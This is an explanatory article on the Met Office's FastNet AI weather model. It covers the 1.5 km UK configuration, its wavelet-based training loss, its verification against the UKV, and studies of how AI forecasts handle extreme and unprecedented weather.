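An experimental version of FastNet forecasts the UK on a 1.5 km grid, as fine as that of the UKV, the Met Office's physics-based model of the UK. When its developers trained it with a new loss function, its maps of wind and rain looked much more like real weather than those of a matching model trained with mean squared error. It still forecasts too little heavy rain. The developers have not published scores for the UKV's forecasts alongside FastNet's, so it is not yet clear which model is more accurate.

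### What a coarse grid leaves out

FastNet's global O96 grid has only about 20 points for the UK's land area. The finer N320 grid has about 250, and a 1.5 km grid has more than 100,000. On either global grid, a Highland glen and the mountains on both sides of it usually share one height and one wind speed. A seaside town may get the temperature of the open sea or of fields far inland.

Nipen, Haugen and colleagues (2024), in *Regional data-driven weather modeling with a global stretched-grid*, give an example from the mountains of northern Norway. ECMWF's global physics-based model, on a grid of about 10 km, missed the strong winds on the summits entirely. A regional physics-based model with a 2.5 km grid predicted strong winds on the summits and lighter winds in the valleys. The Met Office shows a similar contrast between two of its own models for Storm Kathleen in April 2024. The UKV's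 maps showed intense bursts of rain and the effects of mountains and coasts on the wind, but the Global Model's did not.

Showers are even harder to forecast. Clark (2015), a meteorologist at the University of Reading, explains that weather services designed their coarse models to prevent storms from forming. In the real atmosphere, storms release the instability that builds up when warm, moist air lies under colder air. Coarse models cannot simulate the storms, so they use a parameterisation to remove the instability and approximate the storms' overall effect. These models cannot show how several storms organise into one long-lived system.

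This happened in June 2014, when isolated afternoon showers over England grew into a small, intense system that crossed the south coast at about 5 am Universal Time. The UKV predicted an organised system, though not its exact structure. The Global Model, which then had a 25 km grid, predicted showers that died out as the sun's heating faded.

An AI weather model has no such parameterisation, but it has a similar limit if it learns from coarse data. ERA5's grid is too coarse to contain individual showers, so FastNet cannot learn them from it. Much of the UK's convection, the rising air that produces showers, is too small for even the UKV's 1.5 km grid to represent properly, according to *Very High Resolution NWP Research at the Met Office* by Lean, Hanley and Halliwell.

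### One model for the globe and the UK

Chappell and colleagues built a version of FastNet that forecasts the globe on the N320 grid and the UK on the 1.5 km grid in the same six-hour step. Unlike the UKV and some limited-area AI models, it does not depend on a separate global model for the surrounding weather.

The model has two encoders, one processor and two decoders. One encoder reads ERA5 data for the whole globe, and the other reads the UKV's analyses for the UK. Because the encoders are separate, the two datasets can have different grids and variables. Both encoders feed the same mesh, where the processor computes how the weather changes. One decoder then produces the global forecast, and the other produces the UK forecast.

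The shared mesh has points about 110 km apart over most of the globe and about 4 km apart over the UK. To create it, the developers subdivide an icosahedron 6 times everywhere and 11 times over the UK. As in version 1, the mesh is coarser than the weather grid, with roughly one mesh point for every seven grid points over the UK. Long links connect the UK part to the rest, so information about a depression in the Atlantic can reach the UK forecast without going through a separate model.

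All three components are graph transformers. In version 1, each mesh point adds up the messages from its neighbours. A graph transformer first calculates a weight for each neighbour's message, and these weights change with the weather situation. If a front is approaching from the west, the network might give the western neighbour a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2 between them. Nipen and colleagues, whose Norwegian model uses the same kind of network, chose it because the weights can account for the direction and length of each link. That matters more on a mesh whose links range from a few kilometres to thousands.

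Unlike version 1, this version forecasts rain, both the total for each six-hour period and the rate of rainfall at the end of it. Its forecasts still run to ten days in six-hour steps.

### Four stages of training

The UKV data cover only 2020 to 2022. Three years contain plenty of showers but too few large weather systems. When Nipen and colleagues trained their model on two or three years of data alone, it forecast the development of large systems poorly, so they first trained it on decades of global weather and then added the regional data. Chappell and colleagues did the same, using Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

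| Stage | Data | Grid | Forecast steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA5, 1980–2022 | O96 | 1 | 540 |
| 2 | ERA5, 1980–2022 | N320 | 1 | 720 |
| 3a | ERA5 and UKV, 2020–2022 | N320 and 1.5 km | 1 | 800 |
| 3b | ERA5 and UKV, 2020–2022 | N320 and 1.5 km | 2 to 12 | 400 |

In stages 1 and 2, the model learns how weather develops around the globe, starting on the coarse grid, which needs less compute. Stage 3a adds the second encoder and decoder and the fine part of the mesh. Stage 3b trains the model on its own output, with rollouts of up to three days.

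From stage 3a onwards, the global forecast counts for 67 per cent of the loss and the UK forecast for 33 per cent. The developers had to set this split because the loss function would otherwise weight each region by its area. The UKV's 1.5 km grid covers about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's surface. If the loss per square kilometre were the same everywhere, halving it over the UK would reduce the total by 0.1 per cent, so training would place almost no emphasis on the UK forecast. With a weight of 33 per cent, the same improvement reduces the total by about a sixth.

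A high regional weight can also make some forecasts worse. Nipen and colleagues gave 33 per cent of the loss to a Nordic region that covers 1.2 per cent of the globe. This improved most of their regional scores, but a lower weight gave better forecasts of sea-level pressure. They suspected overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of general patterns. Chappell and colleagues used only one regional weight, so their results do not show whether another would suit the UK better.

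The four stages took 2,460 GPU-hours in total, or about three days on the 16 to 64 chips that the developers used at each stage. The Norwegian model took about 6,300 GPU-hours, but on different chips, so the comparison is only rough. The new loss function slowed the first two stages by about 20 per cent compared with MSE. It did not slow the third, where loading the data took longer than calculating the loss.

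### A loss function that works locally

AMSE, the loss function used in the last stage of training version 1.1, measures errors in the strength and the pattern of weather features separately at each scale. A version of AMSE for the UK can use a Fourier transform, which turns a map into regular waves that run from one edge to the other. If a forecast is too smooth over the Scottish Highlands, the Fourier version measures this as short waves that are too weak. Many waves together can still describe a local feature, but strengthening any one of them changes the map all the way from Shetland to Cornwall, including places where no detail was missing.

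Chappell and colleagues replaced the waves with wavelets, short ripples that die away after a few crests. A Fourier transform shows how strong each wavelength is across the whole map, and a wavelet transform also shows where on the map each one occurs.

The calculation first separates the finest detail from the map, which leaves a smoother map at half the resolution. It then does the same to each smoother map in turn, producing six levels of detail for the UK. Level 1 contains features a few kilometres across, and each further level contains features about twice as large. A very smooth map of the broad pattern remains at the end.

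At each level, the transform also sorts the detail into six directions, so it separates a rain band running from south-west to north-east from one at right angles to it. Each place has one complex number for every level and direction. The size of the number gives the strength of the ripple there, and its angle gives the position of the crests.

Write a for such a number in the forecast and b for its counterpart in the real weather. For one level and direction, P is the sum of |a|² over all places and Q is the sum of |b|². The coherence C compares the forecast with the real weather place by place:

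C = Σ Re(a b*) / √(PQ)

Here b* is the complex conjugate of b, and Re means the real part. The AMSE formula then adds the strength error, (√P − √Q)², to the pattern error, 2 max(P, Q) × (1 − C).

The total sums over all levels and directions, then adds the ordinary squared error of the smooth map that remains. The developers weighted all levels equally, though they could have given some more weight than others.

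For example, suppose the real weather has a ripple of strength 1 over the Highlands and none over East Anglia, and that every forecast places the crests correctly.

| Forecast | Highlands | East Anglia | Strength error | Pattern error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right place, half strength | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spread over both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Wrong place, full strength | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

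The strength error is zero in the last two rows because P adds up the whole area, so too much detail in one region can offset too little in another. The pattern error detects this mistake because it compares the forecast with the target at each place. Because P covers the whole area, the wavelet loss is not purely local, but each wavelet reaches only a short distance, so the corrections stay close to the errors.

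### The blurred map

To see how the loss functions respond to blurring, the researchers slightly blurred a real map of air temperature at 2 m over the UK and treated the result as a forecast. The blur removes almost all variation at wavelengths below about 9 km, about 70 per cent of the amplitude at 18 km and a quarter at 36 km. It leaves larger patterns nearly intact.

The wavelet loss came mainly from the scales that the blur had affected. Levels 2 and 3 contributed about 81 per cent of it, and the smooth map that remains after the last level contributed almost none. Level 1 contributed less than levels 2 and 3, although the blur had damaged it most, because temperature varies little at the finest scale even without the blur.

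The researchers then mapped the gradient, which shows how a small change to the forecast at each point would alter the loss. The gradient determines what training corrects. With the Fourier-based loss, it covered much of the map, although most of the missing detail was over land. With the wavelet loss, it was concentrated over land and followed the terrain, especially in the Highlands, where temperature changes sharply between summits and glens. The MSE gradient was also in the right places, because it is proportional to the error at each point, but it did not distinguish a lack of fine detail from other errors.

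A second example used the weather from six hours earlier, with some random noise added, as the forecast. Most of the error was in the broad pattern, and the smooth remainder contributed 80 per cent of the wavelet loss. So fine detail does not dominate the wavelet loss when the large weather systems are wrong.

The wavelet loss had a practical benefit for rainfall during training. Early in stage 3a, the squared error for six-hour rainfall stopped falling, but the wavelet loss continued to fall. The model was still learning about the structure of rain, though this was barely reflected in the squared error.

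### Scoring a forecast by its neighbourhood

A sharp forecast with a shower 3 km out of place scores badly in a point-by-point comparison, for the same reason that MSE encourages blurring. Met Office scientists had encountered this problem with physics-based models years earlier. In *Applying a single-observation-forecast neighbourhood framework to the verification of km-scale NWP*, Mittermaier (2013) reported that routine scores made it hard to prove consistently that a finer model was better. Exact matching hid skill in forecasting other variables as well as rain.

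Her solution, High-Resolution Assessment (HiRA), compares each observation with all the forecast points in a square around it. It treats these points as members of an ensemble and scores them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This score is the points' average error minus half the average difference between them.

Suppose a rain gauge records 6 mm. One forecast has 6 mm at three of the nine nearest points and none at the other six, including the point at the gauge. Another has 2 mm at all nine. At the gauge itself, the first forecast is wrong by 6 mm and the second by 4 mm. With HiRA, the first scores 4 − 1.33 = 2.67 and the second scores 4. Lower scores are better, so the first forecast now ranks higher because it has the right amount of rain nearby.

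Chappell and colleagues used squares of 3, 7 and 11 points a side, or 4.5, 10.5 and 16.5 km. For rain they also used the Fractions Skill Score (FSS). For each neighbourhood, it compares the fraction of forecast points where rainfall exceeds some threshold, f, with the fraction of observed points, o:

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / Σ(f² + o²)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2023) gives a formula for a narrow band of rain that is forecast correctly except for its position. If the band is d grid points out of place and the neighbourhood is w grid points wide, the score is 1 − d/w. On a 1.5 km grid, a band 6 km out of place scores 0 in a neighbourhood 6 km wide, 0.64 in one 16.5 km wide and 0.81 in one 31.5 km wide.

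Many forecasters treat a score of about 0.5 as the minimum for a useful forecast. Lledó, Haiden and colleagues, in *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, consider this a reasonable guide in most cases, but Antonio and Aitchison note that forecasts that score lower can still have considerable skill. The threshold matters little when comparing two versions of one model.

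### The test on 2023

The developers trained three models with the same architecture but a different loss for each: MSE, a Fourier-based AMSE and the wavelet loss. They ran each model every six hours from 1 January to 21 December 2023, a year outside the training data, producing about 1,400 forecasts per model. They compared the forecasts with the UKV's analyses, radar rainfall estimates and readings from 114 UK weather stations. They adjusted the temperature comparisons by 6.5 °C for each kilometre of height difference between a station and the model's terrain.

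| Measure | Wavelet model compared with MSE model | Wavelet model compared with Fourier model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at weather stations | Slightly worse, most clearly for rain | Slightly better in most cases |
| HiRA at weather stations | Mostly better, most clearly for wind | Mostly better, especially in larger neighbourhoods |
| Amount of detail at each scale | Much closer to the UKV's analyses | Closer |
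| FSS for rain, one day ahead | Better at almost all thresholds and sizes | Slightly better at most |

The models differed little in accuracy but greatly in fine detail. The MSE model lacked a little detail in temperature and much more in wind and rain, and the wavelet model restored most of it. The wavelet model also largely removed the artificial patterns that the mesh had left in the MSE model's forecasts. This is evidence that the restored detail is not simply noise, because noise would also have added power at the mesh's scales.

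Making the forecasts sharper raised their RMSE only slightly. The better HiRA scores do not prove that the wavelet model puts showers close to the right places. As Chappell and colleagues point out, a forecast can also score better by getting the typical local wind speed right or by varying by the right amount.

The wavelet model can be compared more directly with the MSE model than with the Fourier model. The MSE and wavelet models each used one loss function throughout global and UK training. The Fourier model was trained on global weather with MSE and used AMSE only for the UK, from stage 3a onwards. The wavelet model's lead over the Fourier model was most widespread in upper-air RMSE, and the difference in global training may account for part of that lead.

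### Rain

Rain remains the weakest part of the forecast. In an example from 14 October 2023, the MSE model spread weak rain over large areas. The wavelet model produced sharper, heavier bursts that looked more like the radar picture, but neither model matched it.

To check the whole year, the researchers ranked the forecast and observed rainfall amounts from lowest to highest and compared the two lists. This tests whether a model produces enough light, moderate and heavy rain, regardless of where and when it fell. All three models produced too little of the heaviest rain, even one day ahead. The wavelet model came closest to the observations. The shortfall was worse for the rate of rain at a single moment than for six-hour totals.

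The FSS results need careful interpretation. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) shows that the score depends on how often a forecast predicts heavy rain as well as where it predicts it. Suppose the forecast and observed fractions have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, which is twice the observed average. Antonio's formula then gives a score of 0.60 for a forecast that predicts heavy rain as often as it occurs, 0.54 for one that predicts it half as often, and 0.62 for one that predicts it 50 per cent too often.

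The MSE model forecasts heavy rain too rarely, so the wavelet model's higher FSS may come partly from predicting it more often. That is an improvement, since even the wavelet model forecasts heavy rain too rarely, but a model can predict heavy rain more often without placing it more accurately. To remove this effect, Antonio recommends thresholds based on percentiles, such as the wettest 1 per cent of points in each map. He also finds that the score still tends to favour smooth forecasts, but that bias would have helped the MSE model, so it cannot explain the wavelet model's lead.

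Six-hour steps may be part of the problem. Clark says a thunderstorm lasts a couple of hours, so one can form and disappear between two steps. The UKV calculates the weather every minute, and moving showers leave long streaks in its maps of six-hour rainfall. Neither the wavelet model nor the MSE model fully reproduces these streaks.

Heavy rain is also hard to forecast with physics-based models. Lledó and colleagues tested ECMWF's high-resolution global model over Europe in one winter month and one summer month of 2019. For daily totals above 20 mm, the model had some skill in winter at short lead times and over large areas, but little in summer.

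### Is it as good as the UKV?

The three models in the 2023 test were trained differently, so the scores show which training method works best, but not whether any of the models matches the UKV. The only UKV forecast that Chappell and colleagues present is a map for the October example, made six hours ahead, while the AI forecasts beside it were made 24 hours ahead.

The power spectra cannot resolve the question either, because they compare FastNet with the UKV's analyses, which also supplied its training data. A perfect match would mean that FastNet had learned to produce maps as detailed as the UKV's, with any faults in how the UKV represents showers. A fairer test would be to score the UKV's own 2023 forecasts against the weather stations and the radar, as the developers did with FastNet's.

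Such comparisons in other countries have had encouraging results. Nipen and colleagues tested their AI model for a year against MEPS, the physics-based model that Norway uses for its public forecasts. Its temperature forecasts were about as accurate as MEPS forecasts made a day later. The two models were similarly accurate for wind speed overall, but the AI model predicted too few strong winds and underestimated heavy rain. A Swiss model in *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) was more accurate than its physics-based counterpart for key variables near the surface.

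The benefit of the fine grid is also untested, because all three versions of FastNet forecast the UK at 1.5 km. A comparison from the United States suggests the benefit could be smaller than it appears on the maps. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) scored 32 months of rainfall forecasts from GraphCast, on a grid of about 28 km, and from a physics-based model with a 3 km grid, using neighbourhoods of the same physical size for both. The 3 km model was better at predicting extreme rain only at short lead times. From 24 hours onwards, GraphCast was slightly better at distinguishing occasions with heavy rain from those without. Comparing the accuracy of FastNet's UK forecasts with that of its own 31 km forecasts would show how much the extra detail adds.

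Even an accurate 1.5 km model could not predict which streets will get a shower in three days' time. Clark, Roberts and colleagues conclude in *Convection-permitting models* (2016) that the smallest features of showers are so unpredictable that forecasters need ensembles to show the uncertainty. The UK version of FastNet gives a single forecast, so at longer lead times its sharp showers are examples of what could happen rather than predictions of where rain will fall. Chappell and colleagues suggest using the wavelet loss in models that produce a range of forecasts.

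The developers would also have to change the data the model starts from. Nipen and colleagues switched from ERA5 to ECMWF's live analyses when they added their regional data, because their model would start from live analyses in daily use. Chappell and colleagues used ERA5, which arrives five days late, for the global data in all four stages. The Met Office was still developing regional UK forecasts in November 2026, and the FastNet maps it publishes each day are global.

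## Can a model trained on past weather be trusted with extreme or unprecedented weather?

Forecasters should not yet rely on FastNet alone for weather more extreme than any in its training data. Its developers have looked at its forecasts of Hurricane Ian, Storm Ciarán and the strongest winds of 2022, but the larger studies of unprecedented weather tested other AI models. One of those models failed badly on storms stronger than any in its training data. Newer models that produce ensembles have forecast record heat more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but the published versions of FastNet give only a single forecast.

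### Storms missing from the training data

A physics-based model applies the same equations to a record-breaking storm as to any other. An AI weather model learns from training data that may contain no storm as strong as the next one. Researchers call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the record.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created gray swans for FourCastNet, an AI weather model, by removing from its training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This cut a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above on the five-category scale. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another on data that lacked a random quarter but kept the strong storms.

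The researchers then tested all three versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The two trained on strong storms forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. In the third version's forecasts, central pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while a Category 5 storm in ERA5 is below 970 hPa. When a storm's pressure was already below 988 hPa at the start, this version forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

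All three versions were about equally accurate for global weather and for the storms' tracks, so ordinary scores did not reveal the problem. FastNet's good RMSE for 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how well it would forecast a storm unlike any in its training data.

The researchers also trained versions of FourCastNet on data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than the version trained without strong storms anywhere, so FourCastNet had applied what it learned from storms in one ocean to storms in another. Deep lows outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although their pressures were just as low. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing moisture, while lows outside the tropics draw theirs mainly from temperature contrasts, so wind and pressure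 develop differently in the two.

Dubai flooded in April 2024 when about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around the city, according to ERA5. The most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

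The training data contained many similar weather systems that brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers conclude that the successful models learned from these systems, a process they call translocation. They found no evidence that the models extrapolated, that is, learned from weaker storms how a stronger one behaves. The evidence is less direct than in the FourCastNet experiment, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai rain quite accurately.

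FastNet should be able to use what it learns about storms in one region to forecast them in another, because it applies the same learned functions at every point of its mesh. A storm unlike any recorded in Cornwall but similar to past storms in Newfoundland is therefore less of a worry than one stronger than any of its kind since 1980. The developers could repeat the FourCastNet experiment on the O96 model with fairly little computing.

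Another possible remedy is to add stronger storms to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to a weather model's starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona (2022) until the simulated storm hit the East Coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They list training data as one possible use for such storms. A network trained on them would also learn any errors made by the model that produced them.

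### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on real record-breaking weather. They counted a record whenever a grid point on land was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

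Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was better at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts and take it as strong evidence that the models cannot extrapolate.

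Several papers from 2026 dispute that conclusion. Suppose a town's record is 36 °C, and the temperature in two days is equally likely to be 33, 34, 35, 36 or 37 °C. A model trained with MSE will tend to forecast the average, 35 °C. If the town then breaks its record at 37 °C, the forecast is 2 degrees too low, even though 35 °C was the correct average. This shortfall grows as a study selects more extreme outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that growing errors of this kind therefore do not prove a failure to extrapolate.

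HRES computes one possible course of the weather rather than an average, so it will sometimes forecast 37 °C for the town. It will also sometimes forecast 37 °C when the temperature only reaches 33 °C, but a test restricted to record-breaking days leaves out those false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also used measures that count false alarms, and HRES still did better on them. But according to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the ranking depends strongly on the measure. AI models generally do better when false alarms matter more than misses, and all the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings after every model was statistically recalibrated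 in the same way.

The comparison also depends on the reference data used to score the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues scored most of the AI forecasts against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the 2020 forecasts against the same reference, using each of the two in turn. On heat and cold records, the AI models had lower errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but higher errors when it was the operational analysis. On wind records, HRES had lower errors with either reference. The wind result is the most relevant to FastNet's use in forecasting British storms, especially because version 1.1 still underestimates strong winds.

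Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles with ensembles in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, testing two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. The table shows how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. It also shows the improvement in the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, for records three days ahead.

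| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Brier score compared with ECMWF's raw ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based, raw | 39–45% | – |
| ECMWF, after statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% better |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% better |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% better |

After a simple statistical correction, ECMWF's ensemble no longer missed most of these records, though the AI systems still gave better probabilities. The AI systems' lead was smaller when forecasts were checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations. At those stations, 50 to 52 per cent of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for ECMWF's raw ensemble. The results were mixed when ERA5 was the reference, and ECMWF gave better probabilities of a record at midnight Universal Time.

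Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year. Two days ahead, all four scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records, and three did on wind records. However, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from occasions when no record was broken, compared with 54 to 58 per cent for the other three systems. WeatherNext 2 gave lower probabilities to heat records that did not happen, but was hardly better than ECMWF's ensemble when a record was broken.

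FastNet is more like the models that Zhang and colleagues tested than like these ensembles. It is deterministic, it learned from ERA5, and most of its training used MSE. The AMSE stage in version 1.1's training should reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from averaging, but it cannot supply examples of weather missing from ERA5.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel. The newer results weaken the argument for doing this when forecasting heat, but not storms. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. If so, the Global Model is a better check on FastNet than a second AI model trained on ERA5 would be.

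### Why a single forecast cannot show its own uncertainty

A deterministic model gives the same forecast every time it starts from the same state. In the example above, the town's forecast is 35 °C and its chance of breaking the 36 °C record is 20 per cent. If another town with the same record is certain to peak at 35 °C, its forecast is also 35 °C but its chance of breaking the record is zero, so the forecasts alone don't show which town might break its record.

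Forecasters can learn from past errors how far off the model usually is, but they cannot tell from this average whether tomorrow is more uncertain than usual. Sharper forecasts do not solve the problem either, because a model trained to produce realistic extremes might forecast 37 °C for the first town without indicating that the chance is one in five.

An ensemble can estimate the chance of an extreme event, and fast AI models make large ensembles practical. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which can produce 1,000 members and captures rare events better with them than with the usual 50. If the members are realistic and an event has a true chance of 1 per cent, all 50 members will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, whereas all 1,000 will miss it about once in 23,000 times. At two minutes per forecast, a plausible figure for FastNet, 1,000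 members would take about 33 hours on one A100 or an hour on 33 of them.

More ensemble members do not help if the model cannot produce the event. Sun and colleagues ran thousands of forecasts with the FourCastNet versions trained without strong tropical cyclones, and none reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

The developers could build an ensemble by retraining FastNet with a probabilistic score such as CRPS, as the makers of WeatherNext 2 did. They could also run the existing model from many slightly different starting states, but the quality of that ensemble would depend on how well the model responds to those differences.

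### Do small differences grow as they should?

In a simple chaotic system, errors grow at a steady rate. If they double every two days, halving the starting error always gains two days of useful forecast.

Errors are harder to contain in the atmosphere, because small features change faster than large ones. As an invented example, suppose an error takes 24 hours to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, 12 hours to spread from 250 to 500 km, 6 hours from 125 to 250 km, and so on, halving each time. An error that begins at 250 km reaches 1,000 km in 36 hours, and one that begins at 125 km takes 42 hours. However small the feature where the error begins, it reaches 1,000 km within 48 hours. This is why better observations bring smaller and smaller gains, and why there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

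Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no butterfly effect in AI weather models. When ensemble members started with tiny differences, the spread between them in ICON, a German physics-based model, grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, the spread grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on the size of the starting differences. When those differences were larger, both kinds of model behaved similarly.

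The researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One network, trained on ERA5, produced useful "backcasts" for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the equivalent forecasts, even though backcasting ought to be practically impossible. Friction and mixing erase information about the past, and small errors grow very quickly when a physics-based calculation runs in reverse.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to coarse training data, which leave out the small, fast processes where errors grow quickest. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables, at short intervals, showed rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about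 seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. With one-hour steps, small differences grew more like they do in ICON, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days with 24-hour steps. The one-hour network runs 24 times as often, so accumulated errors may explain some of its poorer accuracy. The experiment with the equations is stronger evidence, because adding the fast variables made forecasts worse even when the step stayed the same.

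AI models may forecast so well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. They learn how small processes affect large ones on average, without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors.

The paper does not test FastNet, and cites Daub and colleagues' report on it only as an example of forecasting centres putting AI models into operation, a stage FastNet has not reached. If the paper's explanation is right, FastNet probably lacks the butterfly effect too, because it was trained on weather maps six hours apart on a 104 km grid. A better loss function would not restore detail missing from the data. The UK configuration is trained on much finer maps, but they are also six hours apart, so it may or may not have the butterfly effect.

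This may matter little for everyday ensembles, because the errors in real analyses are far from tiny. It would matter more if the Met Office used FastNet to estimate how much near-perfect observations would improve forecasts, because the model would probably overestimate the improvement.

Work on tropical cyclones supports limited confidence in how AI models handle larger errors. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used FuXi to search for the starting errors that would most damage five-day forecasts of 12 storms. When they put the same errors into WRF, a physics-based model, the errors grew quickly there too, and in both models they grew faster than random ones. FuXi had therefore learned something real about which starting errors harm a forecast, even if it handles very small ones wrongly.

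### Do pressure and wind still fit together?

A forecast can have a plausible pressure map and a plausible wind map that could not occur together. In a tropical cyclone, above the layer of air that friction slows, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g × slope = V²/r + fV

Here g is the strength of gravity, V the wind speed, r the distance from the centre and f the Coriolis factor, which depends on latitude. The slope is how steeply a surface of constant pressure descends towards the centre. At 20° north, a wind of 40 m/s at 100 km from the centre needs a slope of about 1.8 m per kilometre. If a model forecasts that slope with a wind of only 30 m/s, the right-hand side is about 40 per cent too small.

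Sun and colleagues checked this balance in forecasts from two versions of FourCastNet, one trained with strong storms and one without. The balance held in ERA5 but broke down within about 200 km of the storm centres in both versions' forecasts. The imbalance therefore cannot by itself explain why one version failed on Category 5 storms and the other did fairly well.

Newer models look better on a simpler test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared the strongest wind with the lowest pressure in each forecast storm. GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, both made the peak winds too weak. But with such differences in overall strength removed, wind and pressure varied together much as they do in ECMWF's analyses. FGN achieved this even though its loss function scores each variable and place separately. It also predicted storm positions better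 than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared in 2025. The wind and pressure test uses only one value of each per storm, so a model could pass it and still have the wrong balance at other distances from the centre.

Storms outside the tropics matter more for the UK than hurricanes do, and AI forecasts of them can also be physically unrealistic. Pasquini and colleagues found that another AI model's forecasts of windstorm Poly were both noisy and too smooth.

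FastNet's developers have partly tested how well its pressure and wind fit together. In the strongest winds of 2022, the AMSE model's pressure and wind errors were more consistent with each other than the MSE model's. The Storm Ciarán test is less informative on this point because the developers calculated the geostrophic wind from the forecast geopotential. The disappearance of the honeycomb therefore shows that the pressure pattern became smoother, not that the forecast wind agreed with it. Comparing FastNet's own winds with those implied by its pressure field, over many Atlantic storms, would be a more direct test. The O96 grid is too coarse for hurricanes, with only about four points across the region where FourCastNet's pressure and wind were out of balance.

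## Why build FastNet when other AI weather models already exist?

The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute started FastNet in 2023 because technology companies had moved ahead of weather services in AI forecasting. They wanted a model that Met Office scientists understood and could adapt to the UK. By late 2026, ECMWF, the German weather service and Google all ran AI models operationally, and FastNet's global forecasts appeared to offer little that theirs did not. The argument for its UK forecasts is stronger, because FastNet is trained for them on the Met Office's own detailed data. Version 2 will share much of its software with the European models, so the Met Office can avoid both building everything itself and using another model unchanged.

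### "Ground to make up"

The Met Office had used AI for years before FastNet. Kirstine Dale, its chief AI officer, told Tech Monitor that it had worked with DeepMind on short-term rain forecasts from radar data. The Met Office's *Boosting research at junction of climate science and AI* describes an earlier alliance with the Turing on climate science. But the Met Office had no global AI weather model of its own.

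According to Dale, AI weather models first became competitive with physics-based ones at the end of 2022. In *Can AI transform how we forecast the weather?*, Dale and Hosking credited Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei with much of the progress. Dale later told AI Magazine (2026) that the Met Office had realised "the race had started and we had ground to make up", and that it could not catch up alone.

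The partners announced their collaboration on 31 October 2023. Axios' *The race is on to bring AI to weather forecasting* (2023) presented it as part of an international competition between weather agencies that had previously competed over physics-based models. Researchers planned to build a graph neural network and test it against existing forecasts first, then install it on the Met Office's supercomputer for more routine comparisons.

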